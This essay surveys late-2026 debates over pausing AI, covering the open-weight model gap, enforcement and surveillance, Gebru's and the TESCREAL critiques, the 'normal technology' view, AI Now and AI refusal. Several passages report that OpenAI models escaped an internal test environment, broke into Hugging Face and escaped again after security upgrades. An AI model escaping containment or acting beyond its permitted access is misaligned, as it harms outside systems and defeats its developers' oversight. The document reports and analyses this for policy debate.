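Cooperation can be easier to sustain when players deal with each other for years, as companies and countries do, because cheating can then have consequences that it wouldn't have in a single round. If one betrayal would end cooperation for good, a player that cheats gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. Holding back is then worthwhile for any player that values each round at least half as much as the one before. This incentive disappears if a short lead in AI could become permanent,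 because the loser would have no chance to retaliate.

The companies and the two governments remain close to the original game. In mid-September, TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that none of the executives who had endorsed slowing down had said which model would arrive later as a result. Anthropic has since delayed one training run by weeks. Trump and Xi's September summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed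 to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

None of these agreements penalises racing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Still, a channel for reporting incidents may be a necessary first step, because neither side can punish behaviour it doesn't know about.

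### Knowledge that has already spread

Dally's point about the genie has become stronger since 2023. Several companies now publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the best of these are not far behind the closed models kept on companies' own servers. Once thousands of people have copies, no law can reliably remove them all.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. He took each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. These were the leaders on 3 December 2026:

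| Model | Developer | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Moonshot AI, China | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo (open-weight) | Amazon, US | 323 | 177 |

Other comparisons broadly agree. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the American frontier (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on a different index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3.1 Pro's predecessor and another open model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its money from.

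It is less clear that the gap is closing. Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Kimi's gap then grew to 93 days simply because another 29 days passed. He warned that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap larger.

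These figures are a serious problem for a pause that binds only American companies. If the leading laboratories stopped for six months and Moonshot kept up its pace, Moonshot would catch up in about three months. It might take longer if Moonshot relies on ideas and methods that the leaders develop first.

But supporters of a pause mainly want to prevent new models, which is a different task from recalling existing ones. Anyone with a published algorithm still needs chips, electricity and engineers for a frontier training run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than a hobbyist could train. Companies also choose whether to publish weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot first offered the model only through its own services, and reduced its ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) before releasing the weights. A company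 that can withhold weights for less than two weeks could also withhold them permanently if the law required it.

### The price of enforcement

That reply raises the objection about liberty, because a halt that depends on controlling who trains large models requires somebody to monitor the people who might train them. Hodak's warning about a surveillance state, which Constantin reported, applies most strongly to an indefinite ban like the one Hendrycks proposed.

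At first, inspectors could enforce a ban by watching only a few companies, because frontier training needs large data centres full of specialised chips. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed halved each year, a developer would need only about 3% of the original amount after five years, and many more companies and universities could afford it. The authorities would then have to inspect far more computers or let the ban lapse. Some of those computers would be running other people's private work, which inspectors might see while looking for hidden training runs.

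Others who worry about liberty are more concerned with who would hold the power. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Bret Swanson (2026) called a centralised partnership between government and "Big AI" the ultimate threat, with safety as its pretext. He thought competition among open and closed models was often the best regulation. Vance was similarly suspicious. He found it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and compared their request to a Trojan horse.

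Inspection does not have to mean watching everyone. International inspectors track nuclear material without monitoring ordinary citizens, although uranium is much easier to track than software. A six-month halt at a handful of companies would need little more than access to their data centres and records. A permanent worldwide ban could eventually need the kind of state Hodak described. How much surveillance is acceptable also depends on how bad the alternative is, and someone who expects uncontrolled AI to end human freedom will accept more of it than Hodak would.

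## The Stochastic Parrots authors' reply to the pause letter

Gebru and her three Stochastic Parrots coauthors rejected the pause letter but agreed with parts of it. They supported its call for watermarks and provenance records, which help people tell synthetic media from real media, and noted that they had proposed such measures themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected tech leaders should not decide the future of AI. However, they objected to the letter's account of AI. In their view, the harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems, so the law should make those companies disclose how they build their products and take responsibility for the results.

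Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given", and called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender described some of the claims as "unhinged" on Twitter. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads FLI, replied that citing researchers meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question, not the whole letter. It is doubtful that the four endorsed even that sentence. It is about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and the 2021 paper argued that language models do not understand the text they produce. The four could agree that AI poses profound risks, but they probably wouldn't describe its intelligence as human-competitive.

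### Hype and responsibility

Gebru and colleagues thought that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what AI could do and misled people about who was responsible for it. A reader who imagines a mind behind a chatbot's text may trust the text too much, and may blame the chatbot for harm instead of the company that built it.

The letter's wording partly supports them. The signatories asked whether society should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". For that to happen, a company has to release a model that can write propaganda and somebody has to use it for that purpose, but the question mentions neither. However, the signatories also wanted legal liability for harm that AI causes, and only a person or an organisation can be liable, so they were not trying to excuse the builders, even though their wording was careless about who acts.

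The charge of exaggeration was reasonable in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute cited two papers for the claim that AI had become competitive with humans at general tasks. One was by OpenAI and the other by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. But the charge is less convincing now, given the break-in at Hugging Face and the AI-assisted speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

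In a 2026 interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, Gebru maintained that chatbots still do not understand what they are saying, despite what developers have added to them since GPT-3. She cited a reported incident in which a US military AI system mistook an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer realised that an AI had written the report and that it was wrong.

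That is a good reason not to trust such systems with military intelligence. It is weaker evidence that they are incapable, because a system can be unreliable about facts and still be very good at finding security flaws. A system also doesn't need to understand anything to be dangerous. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan pointed out that the ghosts in Pac-Man are simple algorithms that may not really want to catch the player but are still a threat within the game.

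The point about responsibility is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. Gebru does not dispute that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. She told 澎湃新闻 that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit vulnerabilities and then tested them without properly isolating the test environment, and that the models did what their training had prepared them to do. She argued that calling this an escape by a superpowerful AI hides a failure of basic security. She is probably right about the security, since OpenAI's agents escaped again after the company upgraded it. But the models were capable enough to do real damage once the security failed. Someone who fears a catastrophe can accept both points, because a company that builds a more dangerous product has a greater duty to contain it.

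### What the letter left out

Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" of AI, which is too strong. The letter's passages on propaganda and watermarks deal at least partly with synthetic media. The signatories also touched on concentrated power when they objected to rule by tech leaders and asked for institutions that could cope with disruption to democracy, though none of their demands was meant to reduce any company's power.

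The charge is mostly fair on labour and data. The signatories asked whether society should automate away all the jobs, but they did not mention the people who already work for the AI industry, such as those who filter a model's worst outputs, or the artists whose work companies had used without permission.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) answered that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". FLI pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for action by American regulators against misleading claims about AI. This record suggests that FLI doesn't care only about the distant future, but the letter still omits the demands at issue.

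Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher whose work FLI had cited, disagreed with where the letter drew the line between present and future risks. She had argued that AI already in use could influence human decisions about nuclear war and climate change. She told Reuters that AI could therefore worsen existential threats without reaching human-level intelligence. If she is right, even someone who cares only about human extinction should want rules for existing systems, and a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have come too late to prevent some of the danger.

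### Who should decide

Gebru and colleagues agreed that tech leaders should not make the decisions, but added that academics should not either, because most academics enjoying the AI boom depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, including artists, gig workers, migrants at digitally policed borders, women forced by the authorities to wear particular clothing, and workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs.

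The text of the letter supports the critics most clearly on the question of who decides. The signatories said tech leaders must not decide, but under their proposal the companies would help write their own safety rules, and the people on the critics' list would have no part in writing them. Mark Alfano, another philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, made a similar complaint about the signatories. He thought the real risk was losing control to the very rich, including Musk, rather than to AI.

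The four did not explain how affected people would have a say. A seat on a regulator, a right to sue and a veto over new products are very different powers, and artists, migrants and gig workers may want different things from AI. The 2025 statement on superintelligence partly met their complaint by making public support a condition of building superintelligence. But the public as a whole is not the same as the people most affected, and a majority could easily approve of a border system that harms a small number of migrants.

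### "Adapt" and the preordained path

The pause letter's signatories wanted to "give society a chance to adapt" and to create institutions for coping with the disruptions "that AI will cause". Gebru and colleagues took this to mean that a few privileged people would choose a future and everyone else would adjust to it. They wanted "machines that work for us" instead. They denied that the race to build ever-larger systems was a "preordained path" on which people could choose only their speed, and described it instead as a series of decisions driven by the profit motive.

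If this criticism is a charge of technological determinism, it does not fit the letter, because the signatories thought that society could refuse a technology. The Future of Life Institute listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics as things that society had already halted. The signatories asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds at all. They also wanted to change the direction of AI research as well as its speed, with researchers making existing models more accurate and easier to interpret instead of building larger ones.

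(Gebru and colleagues objected to one item on that list. The signatories described all four as "potentially catastrophic", but eugenics did enormous harm in fact and, the critics added, has never entirely stopped.)

A much weaker version of the charge of determinism does fit the letter. The signatories assumed that society would reorganise itself around the systems companies had already built. They wrote of having "succeeded in creating powerful AI systems" and of reaping the rewards, and their proposed pause did not cover existing products. This assumption left out most of what the critics wanted to discuss, including objections to GPT-4 itself over the data and labour that went into it.

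The signatories and the critics also explained the race differently. The letter describes laboratories as "locked in" a race, which suggests that they would like to stop but can't. Gebru and colleagues described companies as making choices for money. The two accounts are compatible because profit is one reason to race, though how much of the growth of AI models it explains is a question for the economic evidence. The critics can be right about the motive even if they haven't shown that any one company could afford to stop. But they asked for regulation, which would bind all companies, rather than for companies to stop one by one.

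### The charge of longtermism

Gebru and colleagues also criticised FLI, which published the letter. They called it a longtermist institution whose vision of the future includes "radically enhanced posthumans", settlements in space and trillions of digital people. They considered longtermism dangerous because it gives people a reason to neglect those alive now.

Simple arithmetic shows why they were worried. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million future lives on average, since 10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶. Someone who fully accepted this calculation could rank a tiny reduction in a speculative risk above helping 100,000 exploited workers. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* attributes to the philosopher William MacAskill a milder version of this argument,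 that even a small chance of AI destroying humanity's distant descendants deserves as much priority as climate change.

Gebru had encountered this way of thinking in person. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. The difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone matters far more to someone who counts future generations.

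None of this is in the letter, though. The signatories did not mention space or digital people, and they treated nonhuman minds that might "replace us" as something to fear. People can also fear AI without being longtermists, as Jacob Coxon's estimate of the danger within a decade shows. The critics can reject that estimate as far too high, but they would then be disputing a forecast, not an ethical theory.

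Many of the signatories also appear not to have been longtermists. For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails asking early signatories why they had signed. They received 37 contributions, 21 of them from people they spoke to directly. Most of these signatories did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. They talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of large companies. The roboticist Alan Winfield objected to giant companies making fortunes from research that others had funded. None of the respondents thought society could leave AI entirely to the free market.

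The sample is small and self-selected, so it can't show what share of all signatories thought this way, but it does show that a person could sign for much the same reasons that the critics gave for objecting. It also helps to explain why Gebru and colleagues were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line". He signed because he wanted the public to hear that AI was too important to leave to the market, but newspapers counted his name in support of the whole letter.

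### From longtermism to TESCREAL

Gebru later turned the charge into a full theory. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a 2024 paper of that name by Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies that they consider closely related:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance human abilities.
- Extropianism and cosmism are overlapping hopes of settling space and creating new kinds of minds.
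- Singularitarianism is the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalism, in this sense, is a community that tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible, using evidence.
- Longtermism is the concern for the far future described above.

In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, Gebru and Torres point out that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific application. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task, has no specific application, so they argue that nobody can test it properly for safety. They then ask why so many people treat such a strange goal as obviously worth pursuing.

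Gebru and Torres trace the values behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) describes two waves of eugenics in their account. The first wave tried to "improve" the population over generations by controlling who had children, and the second looked to new technology that could alter people directly. One link between them is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres conclude that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the eugenicists survive among people building AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps those people avoid accountability.

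The obvious reply is that a claim's origins do not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which researchers still use, including to measure discrimination. Likewise, whether people could lose control of a very capable AI does not depend on who first made the claim. Origins matter more when the public has to take a claim on trust. If a company says that secret evidence shows its model is dangerous, it is sensible to ask what the company believes and how it stands to gain.

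Another difficulty is that a person can accept one of the seven beliefs and reject the rest. Plenty of people who worry about AI, for example, have no interest in becoming posthuman. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan notes that the label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will lead to deaths. They share assumptions, such as that AI will shape the whole human future, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders notice those assumptions.

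Brennan thinks the underlying dispute is about facts. Whatever their philosophy, people who believe that AI could cause extinction within 30 years will put that risk first, and people who don't will put something like climate change first. This seems right about most of the argument over a pause, but less convincing about extreme cases, where the probability is tiny and the argument depends entirely on the number of future people. Brennan says, though, that longtermist philosophers generally treat such cases as paradoxes to solve rather than as advice.

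Torres's own position shows that the label is a poor guide to whether someone supports a pause. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. The engineering argument in the 2024 paper also favors a pause, because if nobody can test AGI for safety, nobody should build it yet. The signatories of the pause letter had likewise complained that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the new systems.

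The theory also complicates the 2023 claim by Gebru and colleagues that profit was driving the race. In a later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres summarises the 2024 paper as arguing that the race to AGI grew out of a movement that began in the early 1990s. Both explanations could be true if believers chose the goal and paid for the early work, and other investors joined later for the money. But the two explanations point to different remedies. Fines and lawsuits should deter a company that wants profit, but they would do less to deter a founder who thinks he is building paradise. A government that took the TESCREAL theory seriously might therefore conclude that it needed an outright ban.

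### Slowing down on a single path

By the autumn of 2026, company leaders were asking to slow down, but Gebru, a winner of that year's Right Livelihood Award, did not welcome their new position. In the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused them of marketing unreliable products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves.

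She explained her objection to slowing down most fully to 澎湃新闻. People who talk of slowing AI, she said, assume that there is only one technological road and that we are travelling along it too fast. But "AI" is a loose name for many technologies. She described the term as marketing that computer scientists adopted in the 1950s partly to distance themselves from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. John McCarthy, who coined the term, later gave much the same reason. Today the term makes people think of one product, a giant model that a large American or Chinese company trains on huge amounts of data in giant data centres and offers to the public as a chatbot.

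Gebru asked why anyone should treat that product as the only possible future. In her view, the companies have captured the language of the debate. They tell the public that someone must build these systems, either because the systems will bring utopia or because a rival will build them otherwise, so the only choice is to go a little more slowly. She found the Chinese company DeepSeek encouraging because it had used older hardware more efficiently, but it was still training large models on vast amounts of data. She would like small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), she gave the example of Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which works on a small budget to build tools for reviving a language.

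She had already made the core of this argument in 2023, but it fits its new targets better than it fit the pause letter. The letter's cap on the size of new models would have affected the direction of research as well as its speed, because a laboratory that wanted to keep training during the pause would have had to work on something other than a more powerful model. Hendrycks's proposal of November 2026 would have a similar effect, because it exempts narrow systems. Amodei, Altman and Brockman, by contrast, do treat the direction as settled and discuss the speed, since they want to keep building the same kind of AI more carefully.

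The same distinction applies to Gebru's reading of talk about utopia and apocalypse. She told Duran that the companies' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if the "good guys" control it and disaster if anyone else does. Amodei comes close to saying this when he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The signatories of the 2025 statement do not, because they would prohibit superintelligence for everyone.

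The argument doesn't depend on AI being weak or overhyped. If large models can transform the economy or attack computer networks, it matters even more who chose to build them and whether other designs would have served people better. But the existence of alternatives would not make it safe to keep building such models. A government could fund a hundred organisations like Te Hiku Media without stopping a single training run at OpenAI, so anyone who wants to change how AI is developed also needs a way to restrain the companies already building large models.

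Gebru favours taking enough time to test AI systems thoroughly. A law requiring developers to do this before putting a general-purpose model on the market would slow the frontier companies considerably. If she and Torres are right that nobody can test such a system properly, the law would prevent those companies from releasing one at all.

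## Where the critics disagree with one another

Gebru and her coauthors wanted the law to hold companies responsible for the AI they build. Other critics of the industry disagree about what the law should do, and some doubt that it can do enough. They hold at least three positions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society slowly and want governments to prepare institutions for it. The AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society, wants to reduce AI companies' power. A looser group of academics and writers wants people to refuse AI, or at least to treat refusal as a serious option.

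### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the pause letter before the joint Stochastic Parrots statement was published. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), they agreed that misinformation, jobs and safety were real concerns, but thought the signatories had picked a speculative version of each. The letter warned of floods of propaganda, for example, although propagandists find it much harder to spread false stories than to write them. Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about people trusting plausible text. The news site CNET, for instance, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41.

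They also thought a pause would fail because language models were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the know-how was widespread, and a compressed model roughly as capable as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. The laptop example is a stronger argument against recalling old models than against pausing work on larger ones. Instead of a pause, they preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for different uses, such as search engines and medical tools.

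Two years later they set out a full alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They meant the phrase as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation that people treat AI as a tool they can control. They explicitly reject technological determinism.

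Their prediction depends on separating four stages that people often run together:

1. Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. Innovation: companies turn the method into products.
3. Adoption: people and organisations decide to use the products, and learn how.
4. Diffusion: whole industries change their workflows, rules and institutions to make full use of them.

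Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. If a method takes two years to invent, one year to become a product, four years for users to learn and thirteen years for organisations and laws to absorb, the total is 20 years. If AI could invent the method instantly, the total would still be 18 years. They therefore worry less about self-improving AI than most people in the debate. Even with a better model, hospitals would still have to rewrite their procedures, and air traffic control would still have to replace technology from the middle of the last century.

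Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, since renamed AI as Normal Technology, offers some evidence that adoption is slow. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But use of thinking models jumped when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as progress in products, as their scheme allows. The jump also suggests that some barriers to adoption are awkward menus, which a company can remove quickly.

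If most of AI's benefits and harms come from how people use it, governments can influence them at many points after a model exists. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over restrictions on who may build models. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarized their advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

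The second half of that advice separates them from most other critics. They want AI to spread and do not consider themselves AI sceptics.

### What would prove the normal-technology view wrong

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to correct the many readers who had taken "normal" to mean "minor". In an ideal world, they wrote, their original essay would have been called "AI as Technology". They thought AI's social effects would be hard to predict, and noted that AI companions and "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers. They also denied that their forecast depended on AI progress stalling, and said that people should not become more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing model or less sympathetic after a breakthrough.

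A theory is hard to test if no new model can count as evidence against it, but Narayanan and Kapoor did say what would weaken theirs. They admitted in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement. They went further in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon becomes superintelligent. Both sides defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans do, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies develop and deploy it within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

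Nothing like that has happened yet, but one of their supporting judgements now looks weaker. In September 2025 they thought the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Fourteen months later, METR's assessment suggested that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. This is still some way short of AI that improves itself without people. Faster research at Anthropic also doesn't affect the later stages of their scheme, since it doesn't oblige a hospital to change anything.

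Misuse is a bigger difficulty, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but thought that AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), accepts that attackers need not wait for slow organisations. Their case for resilience depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Software that finds security flaws has outperformed people for years and anyone can download it, but it has mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Someone planning a biological attack would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whatever AI can do.

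They regard government action as more extraordinary the more it has these features:

- It restricts people before anyone has shown that the harm is real.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal democratic process.

A pause would be precautionary, but whether it would burden the innocent depends on the kind of danger. If a criminal misuses a model, the developer is only indirectly to blame, whereas OpenAI was directly responsible when its models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. A pause enacted by Congress would not bypass anything. The Hugging Face attack also counts against the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. If an internal test is a kind of deployment, rules about deployment would have to apply inside the laboratory, as supporters of pacing want.

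Kapoor and Narayanan's reply makes a stronger case against long-term restrictions. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, they argue, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones, and would face the same demand with the next technology. The US government once tried to control encryption software similarly, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

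They are surprisingly close to the industry on this point. They write that dangerous capabilities will "inevitably become widely available", which is the point Nvidia's William Dally made with his genie metaphor. They see the spread of capabilities as inevitable, or nearly so, but reject the idea that its consequences are.

Even if a restriction gains only a few months, that time may still be worthwhile. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access might help in the short run. They also admit that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the US government is notoriously bad at. A supporter of a pause could reply that a slow government needs the extra time even more.

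Their latest statement puts more emphasis on how much must change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation, STABL, and wrote that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change". They sort views of AI by two questions: how transformative it is, and how far human and organisational limits will slow its effects. AI executives who expect a century of progress in a few years take only the first question seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues class them as technological determinists. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. Their position is not complacent, but they still want to change institutions more than they want to restrict developers.

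### AI Now and corporate power

The normal-technology view assumes that institutions will use their extra time well. The AI Now Institute is less confident of this because it thinks the companies are reshaping those institutions to suit themselves. Its *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. The institute thinks this is the right question "whether or not the technology even works well", though it adds that the technology often doesn't.

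The argument can hold even if AI improves. Some companies, for example, use personal data to set a different price for each customer. Software that guesses badly overcharges some people by accident, but software that works perfectly charges everyone the most they are willing to pay. Better technology makes customers worse off in this case because the seller controls it.

AI Now makes a similar point about the market for AI. In early 2023, start-ups such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI looked as if they might challenge the technology giants. Two years later, OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Anthropic had backing from Amazon and Google. When the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. AI Now took this as a sign that even the best-known start-up could not reach enough customers without a giant's infrastructure.

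Its programme for changing this has several parts:

- Workers would organise to decide how employers use AI, and eventually to influence what the technology industry builds.
- Competition authorities would break up dominant companies. AI Now drew hope from court rulings that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology.
- Legislators would follow a "zero trust" approach, with outright bans on the most harmful uses, rules for every stage of an AI system's life, and no reliance on companies to evaluate themselves.
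- Local communities would have a real say over where companies build data centres, and governments would stop diverting money from schools and healthcare to subsidise them.

This is a programme of reform, though a radical one, and it could either help or hinder a pause. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, complained that the 2023 letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". Yet campaigns against data centres could slow frontier training more than the letter did, because a company cannot train a large model without a place to house the chips. Competition policy might make a slowdown harder, because six companies can agree to one more easily than thirty, and competition law is one of the obstacles to any such agreement.

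Whether the technology works also matters more than AI Now allows. A strike is powerful when an employer cannot manage without the strikers, and an AI system that could do their jobs would weaken it. Banning employers from using hiring software would be a real sacrifice if the software picked candidates well, even if the ban were worth it, but society would lose nothing if the software picked them almost at random. The unequal power that AI Now describes may exist in both cases, but the best remedy could be different.

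AI Now and the normal-technology camp share some common ground. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from technology come from the people who control it. But the two sides disagree about whether AI should spread. Narayanan and Kapoor think its spread is generally good and look for ways past the bottlenecks. AI Now says that powerful organisations mostly use AI "on us", in hiring, lending and policing, and one heading in its report's opening summary is "It Is Time to Build—Just Not AI." A reformer who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor may see a professional licensing rule that delays AI as a bottleneck, while one who agrees with AI Now may see it as a hard-won protection.

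### The case for refusing AI

Some critics think even AI Now's kind of reform concedes too much. In the debate article *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century*, University of Birmingham academics Mansouri and Bailey (2025) call AI "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation". They think an unrestrained rollout is currently the most likely outcome, but that people can still prevent it.

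In a later article, Bailey and Mansouri (2025) used the European Union's AI Act to explain why they do not expect regulation to be enough. Technology companies had lobbied to weaken the Act's accompanying code of practice, and Meta refused to sign it anyway. The heads of 44 large European firms wanted the Act withdrawn. The EU itself planned to triple its data-processing capacity, so the regulator was also competing in the AI race. Bailey and Mansouri feared that even if the Act survived, it would leave the worst aspects of AI alone.

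They looked instead to people who had resisted AI directly. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a commitment from studios not to replace their writing with AI. Activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on it. In Chile, a community group called Mosacat fought plans for a data centre by drawing attention to the water it would use. Authors have sued AI companies, with mixed results so far, and individuals can stop using AI products.

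These cases show that people can affect how companies use AI, but they are poor evidence that AI is irredeemable. The screenwriters won an agreement about how studios would use AI, which is the sort of thing reformers want. Putting a traffic cone on a driverless car stops only that car, and only until somebody removes the cone. Bailey and Mansouri object more generally that the promise of a quick technical fix from AI removes the need for people to deliberate about how to run their societies. That is a good objection to a government that hands welfare decisions to software, but it is hard to apply to Te Hiku Media, whose language tools serve a community's own aims. Anyone who thinks AI is irredeemable has to explain what is wrong with cases like that.

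Critics also mean different things by refusal. In *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, Paris treats simply saying no as a viable option, alongside cooperatives and workers' collectives that guide technology themselves. She thinks AI need not be everywhere "if enough of us don't engage". *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) treats refusal as only one of the four kinds of action in its title. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) is milder still, arguing that governments should regulate how organisations use AI as well as how companies develop it. It draws this lesson from the Luddites, skilled workers who smashed weaving machines because a few business owners were using them to take over their livelihoods.

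AI Now's own argument shows that individual refusal has a limit. A person can delete a chatbot but cannot opt out of the software a bank uses to judge a loan application. *AI refusal*, the introduction to a special issue on the subject, raises the question of how AI itself might diminish people's capacity to refuse. Where organisations impose AI on people, refusal has to be collective, through a union, a court or a legislature, and it then starts to look like reform.

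### Does "normal" bring inevitability back?

Another critic, Watters (2026), attacked the normal-technology view in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a lecture given on 23 November 2026 for a series on AI in education. She agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that those who predict doom exaggerate AI's abilities and ignore society's power to respond. But she argued that calling AI normal also treats its outcome as fixed, because it presents AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that supposedly always move towards "progress". She drew on the historian David Noble, who studied the corporate and military interests behind industrial automation in post-war America.

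Audrey Watters, who writes about educational technology, also wondered how Narayanan and Kapoor got from "snake oil", a phrase from the title of their 2024 book, to "normal". She doubted that AI had started working as advertised, and suspected instead that people had grown used to the deception. Either way, she considered AI a major problem for society.

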